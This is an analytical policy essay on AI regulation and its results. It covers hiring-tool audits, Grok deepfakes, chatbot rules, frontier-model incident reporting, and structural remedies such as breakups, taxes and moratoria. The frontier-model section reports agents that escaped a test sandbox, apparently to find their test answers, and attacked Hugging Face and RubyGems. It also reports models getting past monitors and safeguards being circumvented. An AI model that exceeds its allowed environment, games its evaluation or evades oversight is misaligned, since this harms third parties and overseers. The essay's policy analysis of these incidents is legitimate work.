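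Only the employer knows how much weight it gives a tool's score, and a recruiter may rarely disagree with the score whatever the official formula. An employer with no published audit may therefore have no tool, have a tool it considers exempt, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". Employers also have a reason to read the law narrowly, because publishing a bad impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue them.

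The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to its complaint line never reached the right department. Relying on complaints was a poor plan from the start, because applicants usually learn about a hiring tool from the notice, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't send one.

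Better enforcement would help, given the gap between 17 and one, but it would not settle cases where an employer says its recruiters make the final decision. For those, the city would need a wider definition or a requirement to register every scoring tool, whether or not it dominates the decision.

### Where the rules did better

Rules may work best when a single company controls the service, outsiders can see the harm, and the law specifies what the company must do. The table lists Grok's public account separately from its app and website because X treated them differently.

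| | Does one company control it? | Can outsiders see the harm? | How specific is the duty? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X | Yes | Yes | General duties to assess and reduce risk | Far fewer images within days |
| Grok's app and website | Yes | Mostly not | Little clear duty in Britain | Users could still make fake nudes in June 2026 |
| Nudify sites | No | Partly, since the sites are public | A clear ban in the EU | Nine of the ten largest stayed online on the first day |
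| Character.AI and ChatGPT | Yes, each company controls its own | Only once families published conversations | Specific in California, but only from January 2026 | New age limits and parental controls, mostly before the law |
| Hiring tools in New York | No, each employer decides | No | Specific about the audit, vague about who needs one | 18 of 391 employers published an audit |

Visibility has the best support. The same company made both versions of Grok and could have restricted both, but it acted much faster on the one that everyone could see. British law also treated the two versions differently, so visibility may not be the whole explanation. Control by one company seems to help as well, because X and Character.AI could each change a service for millions of people with one decision, while New York had to persuade thousands of employers separately.

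The evidence for making duties specific is limited. X acted under general duties, and Character.AI made its largest change without any specific duty to do so. New York's Local Law 144 specified how to calculate the audit results but produced only 18 audits. Its coverage was vague, so employers could avoid the detailed requirements altogether. X's risk reports had a similar weakness because X left Grok out of them. A rule with a vague duty and clear coverage may well work better than one with a specific duty and vague coverage, because the regulator at least knows whom to question.

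These cases are too few to separate the three explanations, and they are not a random sample. The Grok images and the teenagers' deaths became famous because people could see the harm, so they may make publicity look more effective than it usually is. There is also no comparison group, such as a city like New York without a hiring law. All three cases involve victims who could in principle come forward, so they are a poor guide to harms that build up gradually across a whole society, or to a disaster so large that nobody could improve the rule afterwards.

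### Counting the harm

Most of the results above describe what companies did, because there is little data on what happened to the victims. Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas think this is the central problem. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), they call for a standardized, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a LessWrong post, makes the related complaint that there is no standard measure of whether an AI law improves safety or public trust.

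The available figures are almost no help in judging whether the nudify-app business has grown since 2025. Mantzarlis put the business at up to $36 million a year. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) found 135 such apps that a 13-year-old's test account could reach, and put their revenue at $3.9 billion and their downloads at 5.5 billion. That is more than one download for every two people on Earth, so the list must include apps that people mostly use for other things. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) counts Grok as a nudify app and attributes the whole $3.9 billion to Apple and Google, although the Tech Transparency Project describes it as the apps' revenue.

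Incident databases can also contain errors. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million of Grok's sexualized images as nonconsensual. That figure was estimated from a sample that reviewers had sorted by clothing and pose, and it included people in swimwear. Many of the images were certainly nonconsensual, but the sample did not measure how many.

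Esmer and Ozel are right that such data cannot support precise claims about what a rule achieved, but it can support some rougher judgments. The number of images from Grok's public account fell too far for any plausible counting error to explain. A regulator that waited for a perfect measure in January would have left the button on.

From July 2027, SB 243 will require chatbot operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. If the number doubles, more users may be in danger, or the software may have become better at recognizing those who are. To tell which, someone outside the companies would have to check a sample of conversations, including some in which the chatbot made no referral.

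## What rules have done about the most capable models

The laws on frontier models had their first serious test in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's computers. To measure how good the models were at hacking, OpenAI ran them as agents without some of the safeguards that its commercial products have, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the open internet. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, was responsible for most of the attack. The agents got out of the sandbox and went to Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to their test.

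### Who noticed, and when

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training start leaving one another notes on an internal server |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
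| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken control of the server, and switch it off |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests, and agents get out again a day later |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose AI was behind it |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
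| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part and copied four private collections of code. Kahn and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that Hugging Face had to defend itself with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the victim's own defenses limited the damage and an open-weight model helped. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and few hospitals could have defended themselves this way.

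OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp in early July how much the agents were communicating. It also says that the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. OpenAI was therefore guarding its most capable model less closely than the ones it sold. It has since promised tighter containment, more monitoring, more work on alignment and a central process for handling incidents.

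Other escapes soon came to light. Anthropic disclosed on July 31 that its models had hacked three organizations during testing, Fortune reported. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had infiltrated RubyGems, a software distribution site, in May. RubyGems had stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked. It also reports that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics site, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox.

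### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must also send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

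The duty to report applies to "critical safety incidents". Under the law, losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Fischer and Presta think no escape so far has clearly met it. They note that the New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January, use essentially the same definition.

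According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators' late amendments to the bill limited some kinds of critical incident to those that actually cause harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made developers' assessments of internal risks confidential. The analysis describes such changes as a response to the bill's opponents.

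Anthropic's Sam McCandlish instead blamed the gap on the law's compute threshold. Lowering that threshold would bring more models under the law, but it would not have required OpenAI to report an attack that injured nobody.

An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet around May 26. If California had required developers to report any sandbox escape within 15 days of noticing it, the report would have been due around June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, a report on the June 27 alarm would have been due on June 30.

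SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test, so a report might have changed nothing outside the company. The main benefit might have been inside it, where someone would have had to find out what the agents were doing and explain it to a senior person who could sign the report. But state officials would also have to read a large number of reports about trivial escapes.

OpenAI now wants a stricter law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The company reversed its position after disclosing an incident that no California rule required it to disclose.

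### Does European law apply to a test?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI told it about Hugging Face, but lawyers disagree about whether the company had to.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think this arguably leaves out the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones. The Commission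 confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems. Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

A clearer definition might not be enough, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes his argument and the Commission's reply, both first published by Euronews.

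The Commission has given two different answers about when the AI Act applies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

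The narrower answer is easier to defend in court, but it would make the law much less useful. A laboratory with poor containment wouldn't break any enforceable rule until something got out, and by then the harm might be done.

Two details may help the Commission. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol widely available on July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If that release included Europe, OpenAI can hardly argue that the model had not yet reached the market. It can still argue this about the research model, which did most of the hacking. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents did end up acting in the real world, though the drafters probably meant deliberate trials.

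### The investigations so far

The Commission's power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. The duties had already applied for a year, so OpenAI could have broken the law in July. It might argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something that happened before August 2.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes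 loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not found a violation or imposed a fine.

The Commission is also short of staff. The unit that enforces these rules had 36 people when its powers began, The Next Web reported. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them quickly.

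In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has told investors that it expects more than its share of government scrutiny. It also said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

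The FTC is relying on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban is better suited to cases where a company misled customers about its safeguards than to an attack on another business. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order that controls how the company behaves and seek fines if the company breaks it. An order about containment could matter more than a fine, but the FTC would first have to show that poor containment harms consumers.

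Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law instead. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

### Two weeks without Mythos

The fastest government action on a frontier model came in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and used export controls. Kahn and Forlini report that Amazon had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Anthropic's Claude Fable from helping hackers. The Trump administration responded by restricting exports of both Fable and Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone, including its own employees. The administration lifted the restrictions two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened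 the safeguards.

Within a month, a government can take one of the world's most capable models out of use and get its developer to change it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology moves too fast for any rule. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, however, the action was fairly extraordinary, because officials used executive power as a precaution. The administration denies running a licensing system. If it does in effect run one, developers have no published standard to meet, and a company out of favor has little protection.

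The government's intervention also covered only models that companies were releasing. Officials had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol too, and OpenAI released it widely on July 9 after talks about its safeguards. Within days, the model was taking part in the attack on Hugging Face with those safeguards off. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it does not cover what developers do with models internally.

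### What a published risk report can leave out

The American state laws rely mainly on disclosure, but a published report can leave out the most important evidence. A company could report that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and let an outside reviewer see the evidence.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

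METR also knew of examples, omitted from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published text alone would therefore have been too reassured, even if every sentence in it was true.

The company might have good reasons to withhold those cases, since describing how a model got past a monitor could help someone else do it. But if some of the most important evidence is unsafe to publish, someone independent has to see it. California's confidential summaries don't achieve this, because the developer writes them. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 come closer, if auditors can see the evidence behind a company's claims.

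METR's reason for agreeing is also a poor basis for long-term confidence, because a model that is safe because it isn't very capable may not stay safe as it improves. An annual audit could therefore be out of date within months, unless the auditor returned whenever a company trained a much better model.

Disclosure still did some good. METR could check specific claims in Anthropic's report, and customers, insurers and legislators can now ask about METR's criticism. Outsiders had less information about the research model that attacked Hugging Face, which the public first heard of after the attack.

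### Holding companies to their own words

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but a framework can be ambiguous. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a high risk of hacking came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had shown no such ability, according to Fortune (2026).

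OpenAI wrote the rule in its framework, interpreted it, and decided that the model fell outside it. Its interpretation may have been right. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment because it had no definitive way to measure how independently a model can work. California's attorney general can sue a developer over such a dispute, but to win, the state would need evidence about the model, most of which the company holds.

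The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, agreeing among other things to reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should examine whether the companies are keeping these commitments. He suggested that regulators could also restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

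The RubyGems incident would be an obvious place for the Commission to start. OpenAI had signed the code, its agents had disrupted another organization's service for days, and the company had filed no formal report. If the Commission decides that the incident was too minor to report, other developers will at least know the threshold for reporting.

Compliance is incomplete even with duties that are easy to check. Soares reports that the Commission has had to press some developers who had not published the required summary of their training data, though anyone can see whether a company has posted one on its website. These cases don't show how often developers break the rules, but they suggest that a regulator cannot assume compliance with simple duties, let alone difficult ones.

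### Too slow, or only just begun?

People who think that rules cannot keep up can cite almost everything that happened in the summer of 2026. A model escaped and attacked a company, and the definitions in the laws that legislators had already written about catastrophic risk did not clearly cover the incident. The company noticed the attack before the model's developer did. Independent experts who advise the Commission fear that many other incidents go unreported, and that more capable models tend to drift further from what their developers intended.

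The other reading is that the rules had barely begun to apply. SB 53 was seven months old, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. California's threshold was high because legislators had raised it to satisfy opponents. They can lower it, and the largest developer affected is asking them to make the law stricter.

The second reading fits the legal record better, because most of the gaps came from decisions that legislators can reverse. But it doesn't account for OpenAI's failure to understand what its own agents were doing. A company cannot report problems it hasn't noticed, so a wider reporting duty would need to come with a duty to monitor models during testing, and regulators would have to check that the monitoring works.

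The next two years should provide better evidence.

| By the end of 2028 | If the rules had only just begun | If the rules cannot keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of escapes | Developers tell regulators within days | Victims and journalists still find out first |
| The EU's inquiries | The Commission settles whether the Act covers testing, and makes developers improve containment | The cases are still open, or courts find testing exempt and nobody amends the law |
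| Audits in Illinois | Auditors find weaknesses, and companies fix them | Companies pass their audits, then lose control of models in ways the auditors should have caught |
| Serious escapes | They become rarer although models are more capable | They continue at companies that obeyed every rule |

Europe may struggle most with speed. The Commission opened its first case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and did not impose a fine until December 2025. If its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic take as long, it will decide around the end of 2028 whether the companies' containment was adequate in 2026. The decision could set a useful precedent, but the models it concerned would be long out of date. The AI Office would need to order improvements while a case is open, as the American government did with Fable.

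The number of reported escapes will be a misleading measure, because it should rise at first if the reporting rules work. A count of how often outsiders notice an escape before the developer does would be more informative. Hugging Face noticed one first in July, and RubyGems had already stopped accepting new users in May, four months before OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents were involved.

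## Remedies that change the industry's structure

People who think the harm comes from who owns AI companies and how fast they grow want structural remedies, because fixing a reporting duty or lowering a threshold changes neither. Most structural remedies are themselves laws, so the dispute is partly about which laws to pass and partly about whether a government under the industry's influence would pass the ones that threaten the industry most.

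### Breaking companies up

A government can break a company into several competing ones, or it can separate the company's lines of business. Most proposals for AI would do the second. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, for instance, have argued for separating the layers of the industry, so that a company renting out computing power could not also sell AI models.

A cloud company that owns a model can give it cheap computing or add it to office software that customers already pay for. If the company owned no model, it would earn money from every developer that rents its machines and have less reason to favor any of them. Separating cloud companies from model developers would therefore reduce the bundling that AI Now criticizes, but it would not make models harder for criminals to misuse.

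American courts have been reluctant to go this far. In September 2025, the judge in the government's search monopoly case against Google refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. After five years of litigation, he imposed only conduct rules, which ban exclusive contracts and require Google to share some data with rivals.

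Breaking companies up could also intensify the race between developers. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of testing its next model properly, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them test properly is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. Extra competition might also lower the 90%, and ten companies would find it harder than three to agree on limits and catch cheating.

This objection is strong against splitting OpenAI into three but weaker against separating Google's models from its cloud business, which would leave the number of developers unchanged and remove one developer's wealthy parent company. But a developer with no other income may be under more pressure to release its next model. OpenAI and Anthropic are already separate from the cloud providers that invest in them, and both have a reputation for moving quickly.

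### Taxes on computing and profits

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes on data centers' electricity, on chips, on AI companies' revenue and windfall profits, and on the tokens that models process. Senator Elizabeth Warren is a leading supporter of taxing the industry, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

Taxes are better at transferring money than at preventing harm. The retailer's chatbot, for example, earns $7 million a year after paying for electricity and costs shoppers $12 million. A tax on profits would not stop it, because the owner would still keep part of the $7 million. A token tax would stop it if the tax exceeded $7 million a year, but it would also end a hospital tool that processes as much text, earns as much and harms nobody. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines buys no tokens,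 so it would pay nothing unless the law also taxed its own use.

Revenue from a token tax could still matter a great deal if AI replaces many workers, since governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal to spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* describes a talk by Lucas Irwin of Oxford, who also sees such taxes as a possible check on concentrated power.

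### Public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales, payable in stock. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* that the stock would go into a public fund, which Sanders estimates would be worth nearly $7 trillion. The bill would also require companies with other businesses to separate them from AI.

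The government could spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If the fund were worth $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. Sanders expects the first yearly payments to the public to be about $1,000 per person, so if children received them too, almost nothing would remain for the housing, education and health care that the fund is also supposed to support. The fund could not sell its stock, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms make no profit, and big technology companies usually pay dividends of less than 1% of their value a year.

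The votes attached to the stock may matter more than the money. A board with half the votes could tell a company to stop building chatbots designed to keep lonely teenagers talking, without anyone having to prove in court that the design was unlawful. Sanders also wants the board to be able to block decisions that would eliminate many jobs. But the president would appoint its seven members, subject to Senate approval, so a president with a friendly Senate could gain great influence over every large AI company.

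Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason to keep the companies from failing. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could change that. A government that collects $350 billion a year from AI would also be reluctant to slow it down, and would be closer to the rentier state that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

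Milder versions have some surprising supporters, including AI executives, who seem much more willing to share money than control. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested funding a basic income by taxing relevant companies or capital gains, and President Trump has talked about giving the public "pieces" of the industry. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner.

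Governments can also own the computers used for AI. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and New York's Empire AI project gives universities shared machines. Such projects let researchers work without a cloud company's permission. Empire AI began with about $400 million, which is less than 0.1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. A public cluster on that budget can support research but is too small to reduce the companies' market power.

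### Bargaining over AI at work

Workers can sometimes get a say in how employers use technology without an ownership stake. After a 148-day strike in 2023, American screenwriters won a contract that prevents studios from making them use AI. The contract also prevents studios from treating AI text as source material, which would have reduced writers' pay. In Germany, employers need the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor workers.

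Collective bargaining suits harms that outsiders can't see, as when a warehouse speeds up work using software that scores workers accurately. The workers know what is happening, and they can accept the software in exchange for a slower pace or higher pay. An inspector would struggle to set such terms for every warehouse. The AI Now Institute made worker organizing one of five priorities in its 2025 road map.

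The most obvious limit on collective bargaining is that only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Unions also represent people who already have jobs, so they may protect current staff by letting the employer hire fewer beginners. Strikes work because the employer needs the strikers, so if AI can do their jobs, bargaining gets weaker just when workers need it most. Workers would do better to win rights in law or contracts before that happens.

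### The votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026), winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Citizens had started more than half of the measures, and 77% of voters sided against the data centers, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

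*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts measures in thirteen states. In Ohio, a citizens' group helped ten cities and villages propose charter amendments, and all ten approved them. Residents of towns that hold such votes are probably angrier than average, but national opinion has also turned against data centers. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans say they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

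A local ban on data centers protects residents from noise and from competition for water. It gives less protection from higher electricity bills, because the company can build in the next county, where the data center may draw on the same grid. A ban in Ohio also does not affect what chatbots tell teenagers there.

But within a month of the votes, Congress approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and power plants and limits lawsuits against them. The House passed the bill by 249 votes to 176 on December 1, and President Trump has pledged to sign it, according to Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026).

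The act also requires federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. One of its sponsors says data centers could pay $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The extra $3.5 billion a year would reduce what other customers have to pay, but it will hardly slow construction because it is about half a percent of what the four largest spenders are investing in 2026.

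The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls the act a "backdoor bailout" that overrides some of the few powers local, state and tribal authorities have over large technology companies, in exchange for "token ratepayer protections". NYPIRG's *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), a letter from 185 organizations, makes a similar complaint. Heatmap News thinks both sides exaggerate, since the act both helps data centers and imposes costs on them.

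In September the House passed a separate bill on grid costs by 417 votes to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). Congress evidently finds it much easier to charge data centers than to stop them.

### A national moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US Senate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide until Congress enacts a long list of safeguards. These include federal approval of AI products before release, policies that prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth, and a community veto over new sites. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

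The moratorium is therefore a way to force through conduct rules, including the licensing that Marcus and Bengio favor. Supporters include Representative Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). When the sponsors announced the bill in March, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Democrats have since won both chambers, but Trump could veto the bill.

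*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill would pause much less than that, because existing data centers could keep operating and already hold far more chips than a frontier training run needs. The moratorium would also make computing scarcer, which would raise the value of what the largest cloud companies already own, even though the remedy is meant to curb their power.

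### An international halt

Stopping frontier training would require an agreement that covers at least the United States and China. The moratorium bill cites a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. The bill also cites statements by Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that they would support a pause or slowdown if others joined. Their statements are consistent with a race in which companies would prefer caution but fear being the only ones to slow down.

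The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put large groups of chips under inspection. About 320 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly one in 60,000 of the world's supply, could complete a run of that size in three months. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly every advanced chip. Better training methods would keep reducing the number they could safely miss, so the draft would also restrict some research.

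A halt is the only remedy here that directly addresses the risk of losing control of future systems. It would do nothing about models that people already have, so deepfakes, dependence on chatbots and much of the hacking would continue. The world would also lose whatever better models might have contributed to medicine and science. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% will readily accept that loss, unlike someone who thinks the estimate has no sound basis.

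### Who would pass these laws?

| Remedy | Who could impose it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking companies up | Courts, or Congress | A court declined to make Google sell Chrome |
| Taxes on AI | Congress, states and local governments | Many proposals, but no major federal tax aimed at AI |
| Public ownership | Congress; states can build their own computing clusters | A Senate bill, and small public projects |
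| Bargaining rights | Legislatures, or unions and employers by contract | Strong in a few industries and some European countries |
| Limits on data centers | Local voters, states or Congress | Local bans, while Congress sped up construction |
| A halt to frontier training | National governments by treaty | No treaty |

Critics who believe that the industry controls the state have trouble explaining how the state could break up its companies. A breakup would cost a company far more than a duty to report accidents, so the company would fight it harder. If lobbying can defeat a reporting duty, it should also defeat a breakup. Kak, quoted by the AI Now Institute, accepts part of this argument when she says that policy will not succeed unless people build power from below.

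The data center votes are the best evidence that this can work. People who had noticed their electricity bills, and who may have had no opinion about AI models, beat some of the world's richest companies almost everywhere they got the chance. But they won on local land use, and Congress can narrow local powers. Also, few of AI's other harms show up as a specific amount on a monthly bill.

### What earlier technologies suggest

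Governments have tried to restrain other technologies, with very different results.

| Technology and measure | Producers | Substitutes | Visibility of the harm | Ease of copying | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: US safety standards, under a 1966 law | Four main American makers, plus importers | Safer designs | High | Low | 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles in 1966; 1.26 in 2023 |
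| Ozone-depleting CFCs: Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A few chemical companies made most of them | Other chemicals, available within years | Low without instruments | Low | About 1.1 million tonnes used in 1986; almost none by 2010 |
| Telephones: breakup of AT&T, 1984 | One dominant company | Rival long-distance networks | High, on phone bills | Low | AT&T had about 90% of long-distance revenue in 1984; about 45% in 1997 |
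| Encryption: US export controls, relaxed in 2000 | Hundreds | Foreign software | Low | Very high | 656 foreign products in 1997; 805 in 1999 |
| Nuclear weapons: Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five declared nuclear states | Protection by an ally | High | Low, because of the material | Five declared nuclear states in 1968; nine states with the weapons now |

Car safety is the closest match for consumer chatbots because a few companies control the design and the victims can be identified. American road deaths per mile were already falling before the safety standards, by about 24% between 1950 and 1966, but they fell by about 50% between 1966 and 1982. A lower speed limit and better medical care also helped, so the standards account for only part of the decline. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can repeat the same crash test, but nobody can test every conversation a chatbot will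 have.

The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent for an international halt. DuPont, the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, resisted limits for years, then supported a phase-out when it expected to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as Sanders's bill would restrict chip exports. When factories in eastern China used a banned chemical in the 2010s, scientists detected it in air samples. A secret training run leaves no such evidence in the air, and a frontier developer has no equally profitable substitute to sell. The precedent fits sexual deepfakes better, because an image generator that refuses to undress people is still a useful product.

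AT&T's breakup is a relevant precedent for the complaint about market power. Competitors took much of its long-distance business, although local bills rose because long-distance charges had been subsidizing them. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies created by the breakup had bought AT&T and three of the others, so a breakup may need repeating. More competition did little harm in telephone service, but it would be harmful if AI companies were competing to release a model that can hack hospitals.

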